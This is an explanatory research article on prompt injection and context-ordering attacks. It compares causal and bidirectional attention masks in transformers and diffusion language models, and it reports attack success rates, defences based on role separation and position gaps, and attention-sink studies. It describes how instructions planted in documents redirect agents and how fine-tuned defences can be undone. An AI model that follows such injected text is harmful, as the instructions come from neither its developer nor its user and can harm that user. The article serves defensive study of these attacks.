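# How bidirectional attention changes prompt injection and context-ordering attacks

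## Prompt injection, the order of a prompt, and two kinds of attention

Prompt injection is a security weakness in applications that use large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. It occurs when the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from the developer or user. This can happen because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single long string, and the wording alone doesn't establish which parts are instructions. A database program, by contrast, can keep a command separate from the records it operates on.

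Suppose a user asks an AI office assistant to summarise the minutes of a residents' meeting. The user wants the summary in English, but halfway down, the minutes still contain a line from an earlier draft in which the secretary asked a colleague to translate the whole document into French. If the assistant writes the summary in French, it has followed an instruction that neither its developer nor its user gave. The secretary meant no harm, but an attacker would insert an instruction in the same way.

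This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives in material the model has to read, such as a web page, an email or a retrieved document. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the text, as when a customer sends a shop's chatbot a message meant to override the shop's rules. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit the distinction to work by Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and by Greshake and colleagues in 2023. Indirect injection worries security researchers more as assistants become agents that send email, edit files and run commands. The victim is then the user, who may never see the injected text.

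*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the idea. A task has an instruction s and some data x. The application joins them, and the model f returns f(s ⊕ x), where ⊕ means string concatenation. The attacker cannot change s but can change x into x′. The attack succeeds if f(s ⊕ x′) accomplishes a task the attacker chose instead of the user's. In the example, s is the request for a summary, x is the minutes without the stray line, and x′ is the minutes with it.

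The definition also lets researchers measure how often attacks succeed. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, but studies differ on what counts as an attempt and what counts as success.

### How a prompt is assembled

Real prompts have more parts than s and x. They normally start with the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, followed by the user's request and then retrieved text, which the application fetches from a document store, a website or another program. The answer comes last. For the office assistant, the order would be the developer's rules of conduct, the request for a summary, the minutes and the summary. Special tokens usually mark the boundaries between parts.

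An agent repeats this loop many times. It writes a command, the result is added to the prompt, and its next answer comes after that result. After an hour's work, the system prompt may be a few hundred words at the top of a very long text, most of which comes from files and web pages the developer has never seen.

The strings s ⊕ x and x ⊕ s join the same two pieces of text in different orders, and a model may respond to them differently. Position bias is a model's tendency to weigh the same content differently depending on where it appears. A context-ordering attack tries to exploit this bias to change a model's output, either through where text appears in the prompt or through the order of the prompt's parts. Such an attack does not need to contain an instruction. For example, if a model's summary dwells on whichever document comes first, an attacker who can influence the order of the documents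 can influence the summary.

The two categories overlap when the text is an instruction and its position affects whether the model follows it. They are still worth separating, because a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss a set of accurate documents ordered to bias the model's answer.

### Attention and its mask

How much protection the order of a prompt can give depends on how the model processes the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position. It updates the hidden states layer by layer. Attention is the step in which one position draws information from others.

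In the phrase "the bank of the river", "bank" could mean a building or a strip of land until "river" settles it. With bidirectional attention, the hidden state at "bank" can draw on "river" and so represent the strip of land. Causal attention gives that position no access to later words, so the ambiguity can only be resolved at a later position.

The formula for one attention step is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

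The model computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors, with one row for each position. The product QKᵀ scores every pair of positions by comparing the first position's query with the second's key. A high score means the second position holds something relevant to the first. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key vector, stops them from growing merely because d is large. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Multiplying these weights by V gives each position a weighted average of the values, which feeds into its next hidden state.

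M is the attention mask, a square table of numbers that determines which positions each position can attend to. The model adds M to the attention scores before the softmax. An entry of 0 leaves a score unchanged, and an entry of minus infinity makes the corresponding weight exactly zero.

For example, if three positions have equal scores and the mask M is all zeros, the middle position gives each of the three a weight of one third. If its entry for the third position is minus infinity instead, the weights become one half, one half and zero. No wording in the third position can raise that zero, because the mask does not depend on content.

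In causal attention, the mask entry for position i attending to position j is 0 when j is no later than i and minus infinity otherwise, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. In bidirectional attention, every entry is 0, so each position also attends to later ones. For the office assistant, this means the stray line in the minutes can alter the hidden states of the system prompt above it under bidirectional attention, but not under causal attention.

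### Four families of model

Decoder-only models, which include the GPT series and most other chatbots, use causal attention throughout and write one token at a time. The blog post *Diffusion Language Models* points out that predicting each token from those to its left is a design choice with practical benefits. One is the key-value cache, which stores results for text already processed. The model can reuse these results because later text doesn't change them.

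Encoders process a whole text with bidirectional attention and turn it into vectors, but they do not ordinarily generate text. The best-known example is Google's BERT, from 2018. Developers use encoders to search document collections, rank the results, and classify text, including screening it for injected instructions. An application can therefore use an encoder even if its chatbot is a decoder-only model.

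In an encoder-decoder model such as Google's T5, the encoder reads the input with bidirectional attention, and the decoder then generates the output from left to right using the encoder's vectors. If an application passes its entire prompt through the encoder, the system prompt and the retrieved document affect each other's hidden states before the decoder generates any output.

Masked diffusion language models start from blanked-out positions and fill them in over several steps, in any order, usually with bidirectional attention. (The "mask" in their name refers to the blanks, not to M.) ICLR Blogposts' *dLLM* presents the approach as a way to drop the built-in assumption that text is generated from left to right. In 2025, Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way from scratch. The family now extends beyond small research models to Google's Gemini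 Diffusion and its open successor, DiffusionGemma, both of which Comet's *Diffusion Language Models, From Scratch to Production* discusses.

### How often injection succeeds

Practitioners regard prompt injection as the leading security problem of language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it ranked first for the third year running in the list of top risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It would have fallen outside the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. OWASP attributes this to teams putting so much effort into stopping injection that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right but is hard to check from the outside, and controlled tests are a better guide.

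The largest test of 2026 was a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to misdirect agents running on 13 models, most of them released in 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, roughly 3% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

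A failure rate of 0.5% can still mean failures in many scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all of them. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. But counting every exploratory try by every beginner lowers the rates. When the organisers took 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model and ran them against all the models, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the time and Qwen3 VL 235B failed 53% of the time.

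In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents on 40 tasks, such as fixing software and managing files. In 26,220 runs without defences, a language model judged that the injected text had changed the agent's behaviour in 19.6% of cases on average. Automatic checks for concrete traces, such as an altered file, put the average at 15.4%. The highest rate by the judge's count was 41.9%, for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The lowest, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending cap cut its runs short. The next lowest was 8.4%, for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano.

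In the same benchmark, injected text changed GPT-5's behavior in 26.3% of runs, yet the model completed the user's task in 94.3% of runs. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed most of these changes. Explicit refusals were rare, at 1% or less for every model.

The 3% and 19.6% figures measure different things. The competition counted human attempts and usually required concealment, while the benchmark counted automated runs and did not require it. The software around the model also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful cases in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% succeeded again.

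Repeated attempts can also improve an attacker's odds. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the chance of a successful attack was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, success would have been close to certain after about twenty. The slower rise suggests that some situations resist repeated attempts while others give way quickly, a difference that a single average doesn't show.

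Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in its tests of agents, the model improved most in resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published just over five weeks later, describes that model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. OWASP nevertheless advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

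None of the models in the competition or in INFUSE was a diffusion language model, so the figures above describe injection in models that write from left to right. They show that causal attention does not prevent it. Causal attention stops the stray line in the minutes from changing how the model processed the system prompt above it, but the answer comes after both and can draw on both. This may explain why injection still works, though neither evaluation tested that explanation.

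Causal attention could still matter as a basis for other defences. A developer who puts the system prompt first may be relying on its hidden states to stay the same whatever document comes later. Denying the assistant permission to send email doesn't depend on this, so that limit should hold under a causal or a bidirectional mask. Many defences lie somewhere between these two, and as encoders and diffusion models take on more of the work, it becomes practically important to identify which ones need later text to be unable to affect earlier text.

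## What later text can change under each attention mask

The attention mask determines whether text that a user or document adds after a system prompt can change how the model processes that prompt. Such changes are generally possible under bidirectional attention but impossible under causal attention, as a short proof shows for any prompt and any trained weights. Several current models use masks between these two, so the label "diffusion model" or "bidirectional model" isn't enough to tell whether later text can have this effect.

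### Why causal attention fixes earlier states

Let t₁ to tₙ be the tokens of a prompt, and let h(i, ℓ) be the hidden state at position i after ℓ layers. Under causal attention, h(i, ℓ) depends only on t₁ to tᵢ, however many layers the model has. We can prove this by induction on ℓ, starting from ℓ = 0, before the first layer.

Before the first layer, h(i, 0) is the vector the model looks up for token tᵢ, combined in some designs with a code for position i. No other token affects this vector, so the claim holds.

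Now suppose it holds after layer ℓ − 1. In layer ℓ, attention at position i compares its query with the keys at positions 1 to i and averages the values there. The model computes these keys and values from h(1, ℓ − 1) to h(i, ℓ − 1). By assumption, each of those states depends only on tokens up to its own position, so together they depend only on t₁ to tᵢ. Softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, but later tokens add exactly zero to that sum because their scores are minus infinity.

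The rest of the layer processes each position separately. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (Katz, Ringel and colleagues, 2024) describes the feed-forward network as refining each token's representation independently. Normalisation and residual connections (which add a position's old vector to its new one) also use only that position's vector. So h(i, ℓ) depends only on t₁ to tᵢ, and the claim carries over to the next layer.

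Under a causal mask, if the system prompt fills positions 1 to m, text from position m + 1 onwards cannot alter any of the prompt's hidden states, regardless of that text's wording or length.

The proof assumes that only attention moves information between positions, which is true of standard transformers but not of every language model. *DiCALM* (Le, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) converts a family of small models that also use convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions, into diffusion models. The diffusion version adds a branch that takes in up to two later positions. If such a branch ran over a prompt without restriction, its reach would grow by two positions with every layer, and a causal attention mask would not prevent this. Le and colleagues can switch the branch off, and they describe a design that keeps attention causal while the model processes the prompt. The proof also assumes that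 position codes count from the start of the prompt, because if they depended on total length, the length of later text would affect earlier positions.

Under bidirectional attention, the starting point of the proof still holds because attention has not yet mixed the token embeddings. The next step fails at the first layer, where attention at position i averages over positions 1 to n, so h(i, 1) can depend on the last token of the prompt as much as on the first. Softmax gives every unmasked position a weight above zero, so later tokens generally have some effect on h(i, 1).

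The failed proof does not establish how large that effect is. A model could learn to put very small attention weights on later text when it processes its system prompt. This learned behavior would keep the states nearly fixed, but training does not guarantee that it will hold for text unlike anything in the training data.

### A toy model with four positions

A small example shows the difference. A prompt has four positions (system, user, document and answer), whose states are the single numbers 1, 0, −1 and 0. The system prompt raises the answer's value and the document lowers it by the same amount. All attention scores are equal, so each position takes the average of the positions it can attend to. The example has no position codes or residual connections.

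| | System | User | Document | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| After one causal layer | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After two causal layers | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| After one or two full-attention layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first causal layer, the answer's value is the average of 1, 0, −1 and 0, which is 0, so the system prompt and the document cancel out. In the second layer, it is the average of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which is 0.375. The system prompt now counts for more because its value has also reached the answer through the user's and the document's positions. Swapping the document and the system prompt gives −0.375, so changing only the order of the parts reverses the sign.

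After two causal layers, the first position contributes 25/48 of its starting value to the answer, the second 13/48, the third 7/48 and the answer's own position 3/48. Under full attention, each contributes a quarter, so every state is 0 in both orders.

As the proof predicts, the value at the system position stays at 1 through both causal layers, and it would do so for any document. Under full attention, it drops to 0 after one layer because the average now includes the document.

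Real models differ from the toy model in three important ways. Their attention scores are unequal, so a model can learn to give a document almost no weight or nearly all of it. Their states are long vectors, which can hold both an instruction and a line that contradicts it without the two cancelling. They also encode position, so full attention in a real model is sensitive to order, unlike in the toy model.

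Residual connections would also soften the effect. If each position added the average to its old value, the system position would stay at 1 under full attention, because the average happens to be 0. If the document were worth −4 instead of −1, the average would be −0.75 and the system position would fall to 0.25 after one layer. The toy example therefore shows which positions can influence which others, but its numbers don't measure how strong that influence is in a trained model.

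### Protecting the states and protecting the behaviour

This example puts the document worth −4 back into the original toy, without residual connections. Under causal attention, the system position still holds its 1 in every layer, but the answer is 25/48 − 28/48, or about −0.06, because the document's contribution outweighs the system prompt's. Under full attention, the answer is −0.75.

The main limit of causal attention as a defence against prompt injection is that it protects the system prompt's hidden states but doesn't ensure that the model follows the system prompt. When a model summarises minutes that contain a stray line asking for French, the answer positions have to draw on the minutes, so that line is available to them under either mask. Whether the model follows the line depends on the learned scores and everything else training has shaped.

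Fixed states could still help indirectly. In the second layer of the toy example, the answer draws on the system position. Under causal attention that position still holds 1, but under full attention the document has already changed it to 0. An instruction that stays intact until the model uses it may be harder to override than one that has already mixed with an opposing instruction.

Bidirectional attention could also make a model more resistant to injection, because the system prompt's states could reflect a contradictory line further down, and training might teach the model to use that information. Katz and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary comprehension. A causal model processes the opening sentences of a problem before the question, so the states for those sentences cannot reflect which details will matter. This argument and the opposing one are both inferences from architecture,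 and only an injection test on otherwise similar models could decide between them.

### Masks between the two extremes

The induction proof works for causal attention and for any other mask where, if position i can attend to j and j can attend to k, then i can attend to k directly. Under such a mask, adding layers never enlarges the set of positions that can influence a given state. A mask that let each position attend only to two neighbours on either side would lack this property, so influence could travel two positions per layer, or sixty positions in thirty layers.

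#### Segments

Katz and colleagues propose a mask that has the property. They divide a chat prompt into segments, such as the system prompt and the user's message. With i as the position that does the reading, the rule is

M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i or S(i) = S(j), and −∞ otherwise,

where S(i) is the number of the segment that contains position i. Attention is bidirectional inside each segment of the prompt and causal between segments. The first word of the system prompt can draw on the last word of the system prompt, but on nothing in the user's message. When the model writes its answer, it goes back to ordinary causal attention.

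For the office assistant, the effect depends on where the application puts the minutes. If they are inside the user's message, they share a segment with the request for a summary, so the stray line can change how the model processes that request but not how it processes the system prompt. In the toy example, with user and document in one segment, the user's state after one layer is 0 instead of 0.5, the system position's state stays at 1, and the answer after two layers is 0.25. If the minutes had their own segment after the request, they could not change how the model processes the request either. This follows from the mask; Katz and colleagues measured reasoning accuracy and did not test injection.

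They fine-tuned seven open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 170,000 reasoning problems, once with causal attention and once with the segment mask. All seven had higher average accuracy over eight tests with the segment mask, with gains ranging from 0.8 points for Mistral-7B to 6 points for Qwen2.5-3B. These gains are a reason to use such a mask, though four of the seven models did worse on HellaSwag, a test that asks a model to pick the best continuation of a passage.

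A mask is also hard to change after training. When Katz and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with causal attention and ran it with the segment mask, it scored 0% on two of the tests. The opposite switch did less damage, but the model's score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, still fell from 78.2% to 50.3%, about what it would get by guessing.

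The segment design resembles PrefixLM, an older design from the work on T5. PrefixLM uses bidirectional attention over an initial stretch of text and causal attention after it. An application that treats its whole prompt as that initial stretch loses the protection, because the system prompt and the document are then in the same bidirectional region.

#### Blocks

Block diffusion divides text into blocks by length, regardless of meaning. The model generates one block at a time, using bidirectional attention to fill in its positions, and keeps the finished text as context. In the conventional version, attention within each finished block is also bidirectional, so later text can affect earlier text only within the same block.

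Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, built models of 16 and 100 billion parameters this way. They started from existing left-to-right models, which they treat as block diffusion with a block size of 1. During training, they raised the block size in steps to 4,096 tokens, so that a whole training sequence was one block and attention was fully bidirectional. They then reduced it to a small size and ran their evaluations with blocks of 32, so the final mask is much closer to causal than to fully bidirectional.

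Suppose a 100-token system prompt opens the prompt and each block has 32 tokens, counted from the start. The first three blocks hold 96 tokens of the system prompt, and no later text can alter their states. The last four tokens share a block with the 28 tokens that follow, which can alter the states of those four. Adding layers does not expose more of the system prompt, because the first three blocks never attend to the fourth. If the system prompt ended at a block boundary, later text could not alter the state of any of its tokens. This is again a deduction from the published mask, which in Bie and colleagues' equations covers clean text as well as text with blanks. *Don't Commit Alone* (2026), which builds on the newer LLaDA2.1, describes the same structure and adds that training and inference share it.

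Bie and colleagues also use a document-level attention mask, which separates unrelated training documents that share one long sequence. The mask does not separate a system prompt from a retrieved document within the same prompt, so it is not a defence against injection.

Small blocks have spread because they save compute and time. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that nearly all large diffusion language models now generate in blocks, typically of 4 to 32 tokens. They trained about 1,700 models to compare compute requirements. At the largest budget in their main comparison, a model that denoised the full sequence needed 12.8 times the training compute of a left-to-right model to predict text equally well. Block diffusion in the same kind of network needed 9.6 times the left-to-right model's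 compute with blocks of 32 tokens and 4.1 times with blocks of 4. Smaller blocks also shorten the distance over which later text can affect earlier text, although none of this work was intended to protect system prompts.

#### Causal context with a bidirectional block

Some newer models go further and make attention within the finished text strictly causal. Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, trained models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters that can write either left to right or by diffusion. During training, the network processes a noisy and a clean copy of each text. Attention is bidirectional within each block of the noisy copy and strictly causal throughout the clean copy, which serves as the context.

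Fu and colleagues used causal attention in the clean copy because they wanted it to train next-word prediction in the same pass, and a position that could attend to the next word would copy it instead of predicting it. Adding this objective raised average accuracy on six coding and mathematics tests from 62.8% to 70.3%, the largest gain from any technique they tried. Le and colleagues adopted the same arrangement for DiCALM and note that it differs from conventional block diffusion in this respect.

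DiffusionGemma takes a similar approach. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma Team (2026), in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, fine-tuned Gemma 4, a left-to-right model with 25.2 billion parameters, to generate 256 tokens at a time. The same weights are used for both an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, as the team calls it, processes the system instructions and the user's input with causal attention and stores the resulting keys and values. The decoder then works on a "canvas" of 256 positions with bidirectional attention.

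The canvas begins as random tokens, rather than the blanks used in masked diffusion. At each step, every canvas position can attend to the whole canvas and the stored prompt. The model keeps the tokens predicted with the most certainty and replaces the rest with new random ones. It can still revise any token on the current canvas, including those it kept earlier. Each canvas takes at most 48 steps, and about 12 on average. Once finished, a canvas never changes. The causal encoder processes it and stores its keys and values with the prompt's, and the next canvas begins. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes this cycle as one network switching between a causal and a bidirectional mode.

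The DiffusionGemma Team call this an inversion of T5, which has a bidirectional encoder for the input and a causal decoder for the output. If the office assistant ran on T5, the stray line in the minutes could alter the system prompt's states, but later words of the summary could not alter the states of earlier ones. In DiffusionGemma, the system prompt's states are fixed, while the words of the summary can change each other until the canvas is finished. All 256 canvas positions can also attend to the stray line at every step, so the causal prompt does not guarantee that the summary will be in English.

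### Which models keep the system prompt's states fixed

The table applies this reasoning to particular models. It covers only the hidden states of an earlier part of the prompt, so a "no" does not mean that a model resists injection.

| Model | Attention over the prompt | Can later prompt text change earlier prompt states? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-type encoder-decoders | Bidirectional in the encoder | Yes | Katz and colleagues; DiffusionGemma Team |
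| LLaDA | Bidirectional over the full sequence | Yes | Wang and colleagues |
| Dream | Bidirectional over the full sequence | Yes | Wang and colleagues; Bie and colleagues |
| LLaDA2.0 | Bidirectional within blocks of 32 tokens, causal between them | Only within a shared block | Inference from the mask in Bie and colleagues |
| LLaDA2.1 | Bidirectional within blocks, causal between them | Only within a shared block | Inference from the mask in *Don't Commit Alone* |
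| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion | Strictly causal | No, going by the training mask | Fu and colleagues |
| DiffusionGemma | Strictly causal | No | DiffusionGemma Team |
| Mercury | Unknown | Unknown | |
| Gemini Diffusion | Unknown | Unknown | |

A model's ancestry and name are poor guides to its attention mask. Dream and LLaDA2.0 both began as left-to-right models, but Dream's developers gradually moved it from causal to bidirectional attention and left it there. The original LLaDA and its successors fall into different rows of the table despite sharing a name. In the original LLaDA and in Dream, full attention also covers the answer, so answer positions can draw on text after them, which is a separate concern in safety tests of diffusion models.

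Inception's Mercury and Google's Gemini Diffusion are available only through their makers' own services. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the October 2026 version of Mercury generates more than 1,000 tokens a second, accepts up to a million tokens of input, and refines many tokens in parallel. None of these features identifies the mask over the prompt. LLaDA and DiffusionGemma, for example, both refine tokens in parallel but have opposite answers in the table. Inferring from Mercury's speed that it can store and reuse its prompt would be a guess.

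### Reusing a stored system prompt

The same proof explains why the key-value cache works. Under causal attention, the keys and values stored for each position do not change when later text is added. Gim, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Prompt Cache* that the cache therefore does not reduce a causal model's accuracy. For a text of n tokens, storing earlier results cuts the computation for each new token by a factor of about n.

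An operator can also reuse the system prompt's cache for every user. The office assistant's rules of conduct are the same in each conversation and always start at position 1, so the cached results match what the model would compute afresh, apart from small rounding differences. Katz and colleagues made the system prompt a separate segment partly to allow this reuse. Bidirectional attention inside the segment doesn't prevent it, because the segment is complete before the user types anything.

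Cached results are harder to reuse for text later in the prompt. A transformer's stored results for a document depend on its position and the text before it, so the cache is exact only when both are the same. Gim and colleagues relax this requirement by processing frequently used passages separately and joining the stored results. This amounts to a mask that stops each passage from attending to the others, and similar masks appear in designs that make the order of retrieved documents irrelevant. Gim and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an approximation. In their tests on questions about long documents, accuracy did not drop significantly, and the first word of the answer arrived up to 8 times sooner on GPUs and up to 60 times sooner on CPUs.

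Under full attention, even a system prompt at position 1 can't be cached exactly. In the toy example, the system position's state after one layer is 1 when the system prompt stands alone, 0.5 once the user's request is added, and 0 once the document is added. A cache made at the start would still hold 1. Only the first layer's keys and values stay correct, because the model computes them before any positions mix. Katz and colleagues give this as the reason BERT is impractical for writing text one token at a time, because each new token changes the attention computation and the model has to recompute the states that depend on it.

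Each time a full-sequence diffusion model fills in a blank in its answer, the states of the whole prompt shift slightly, including those of the system prompt. Wang and colleagues state that such models cannot reuse a key-value cache, but engineers reuse old results as an approximation because recomputing everything at every step is slow. Shen (2026), in *Flash-dLLM*, calls the lack of effective caching a main obstacle to using diffusion models in practice. His software combines cache reuse with a faster way of checking several tokens at once. It ran 5.1 times as fast as the strongest earlier method on a set of school mathematics problems and 11 times as fast on a programming test. Shen reports that quality held up, but good answers on these tests don't show how far the stored states have drifted from the correct ones.

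Approximate reuse also changes what later text can affect. If an operator computes a system prompt's cache once and never updates it, the prompt's states stay fixed even in a model with full attention. The model then effectively runs with a mask it was not trained with, and the mask-swapping experiment by Katz and colleagues gives some reason to worry that this makes it less accurate. If the software refreshes the cache every few steps, the document can alter the system prompt's states at each refresh. Whether those states are fixed in a model of this kind therefore depends on the settings of the software that runs it as well as on the published attention mask.

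## System prompts placed first

Putting the system prompt first could help a model follow it for three reasons. Under causal attention, later text can't alter the prompt's hidden states. Training may also have taught the model to treat opening text as authoritative. Finally, the opening is next to the attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, which causal models usually form at position 1. The causal mask guarantees only the fixed hidden states. Researchers have to measure the other two effects because they come from training.

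### A learned preference for opening text

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, asked whether models fine-tuned to resist injection learn which text comes from the developer, or only what attacks look like. They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which trains models to prioritise certain sources when instructions conflict. Their system prompts told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for personal investment advice. They then added a sentence lifting the restriction, which a developer, but not a user, is entitled to do.

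The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The original model's rates were 100% and 74%, so fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to who wrote the sentence. A test that put attacks only in the user's message would have missed this difference and shown near-perfect safety.

For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on harmless examples and tested on attacks, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising attack patterns. They used about 2,300 examples built on 50 system instructions, each with user text that could be read as either material to work on or a request. For instance, the system instruction is to sort questions into facts, opinions and hypotheticals, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model should output "Hypothetical" rather than answering the question.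 They fine-tuned only the matrices that produce queries and keys, so within each layer the training changed where the model attends, not how it computes the values.

In the tests, the system prompt made the model a password checker. The attacks came from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to get past such a model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that Llama-3-8B-Instruct handled correctly.

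| Attack set | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | With swapped examples added | With a position gap instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| Tensor Trust extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 | 62 |
| Tensor Trust hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 | 37 |

When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, the fine-tuned model's outputs barely changed. The model had partly learned to recognise developer instructions by the type of task, so it treated a grammar check as an instruction wherever it appeared. Adding training examples with the two contents swapped removed much of this problem and gave the results in the fourth column.

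Ordinary system prompts could still expose a weakness in the improved model. Developers often open with general lines such as "You are an AI assistant" before stating the task, and when Wang and colleagues inserted such lines before the key instruction, the model began to follow the user's attacks. In a simplified test that compared the scores of single output words, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after the first insertions and kept falling slowly as they added more. The same lines did much less harm when placed after the key instruction.

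The inserted lines had their own meaning, so the researchers also tried inserting empty filler tokens and, separately, changing only the position numbers of the key instruction so that it appeared further from the start. Both changes gradually weakened the model's adherence to the instruction. The researchers concluded that the model gave special status to whatever was nearest the beginning and treated the rest of the system prompt much like the user's message. The renumbering test is the best evidence because it didn't change the prompt's text.

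Llama uses causal attention, so the key instruction's hidden states were fixed in all of these failures, and the model followed the attack anyway.

The remedy Wang and colleagues propose also relies on position numbers. They keep the numbers consecutive within each role but add a gap between roles. If the last system token is number 8 and the gap is 512, the first user token becomes number 521 instead of 9. The last column of the table shows the effect without the swapped examples. The gap nearly doubled Llama's score on Tensor Trust extraction but lowered its score on Gandalf Summarization by five points. The score for Google's Gemma-2-9b rose from 70% to 92% on extraction and from 37% to 50% on hijacking. Training the role markers more heavily changed Llama's scores by at most three points.

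Combining the gap with the swapped examples beat every alternative tested on all four attack sets in both models. One of those alternatives, training on prompts with general lines already inserted, also helped. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks was 96% to 97% with a gap, compared with 98% without one.

These results show that a model can do well on tests of resistance to attacks while relying on position, and that adding one friendly sentence at the top of the prompt can then undo much of the protection. But the models were small open ones from 2024, fine-tuned on a narrow task in which the user never has a legitimate instruction to give, so we can't infer from them how strongly a current commercial model depends on the opening of its prompt.

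### The sink at the first token

Wang and colleagues suspect that the attention sink makes the shortcut easy to learn, because a pre-trained model already has a strong way of marking the first tokens and has seen far fewer role markers, but they didn't test this.

The sink is well documented. Each transformer layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, 99% did on natural text and 91% on random tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 405B put almost 80% of its attention on the start token in a typical prompt.

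This happens because softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. Under a causal mask, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. Gu and colleagues found that its value vector is unusually small, so a head that puts most of its weight on this sink adds little to the result.

Barbero and colleagues argue that this is useful because it stops deep models from blending tokens too much. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the hidden states if they had removed the start token.

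The start token, which acts as the sink, usually comes before the system prompt and carries no instruction, so attention to it isn't attention to the system prompt. If it takes 80% of the attention, the system prompt and the retrieved document share the other 20%. The sink could therefore weaken the influence of both the document and the system prompt, but this is an inference, since neither study measured injection.

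Earlier work that Barbero and colleagues build on gives a better reason to expect early text to count for more. Causal models are more sensitive to earlier tokens because those tokens can reach the answer by more routes. The toy model showed the same advantage under causal attention but not under full attention.

The position of the sink also depends on the mask. Gu and colleagues trained small models (about 60 million parameters) in which the first few tokens could all attend to each other. With five such tokens, the sink was no longer confined to the first and also appeared among the other four.

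### Sinks in diffusion models

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) found sinks in all three masked diffusion models they examined: LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and MMaDA-8B, a text-and-image model built from LLaDA. The sinks could appear in the middle or at the end of the text, and many moved from one generation step to the next.

In LLaDA, attention sinks formed on punctuation, white space and end-of-text markers. They often stayed in place for several steps and then vanished. In the example Rulli and colleagues traced, the largest sink moved right as the model filled in its answer. Dream's sinks depended more on position than on content, and often began at the rightmost blank and moved left as the model filled in the blanks. MMaDA had fewer sinks, and most stayed in place.

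Rulli and colleagues then blocked attention to the strongest sinks while the models solved school mathematics problems, and did the same with the left-to-right Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| LLaDA-8B | 76 | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| MMaDA-8B | 54 | 53 | 54 | 37 |
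| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On a programming test, Llama's score fell from 66% to zero when the researchers blocked one attention sink, while none of the diffusion models got worse. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers chose which sinks to block based on the previous step's attention. The block would have missed any sink that had since moved, which could account for part of the diffusion models' resilience. Rulli and colleagues attribute the resilience to bidirectional attention and to the way these models fill in only the tokens they are most confident about.

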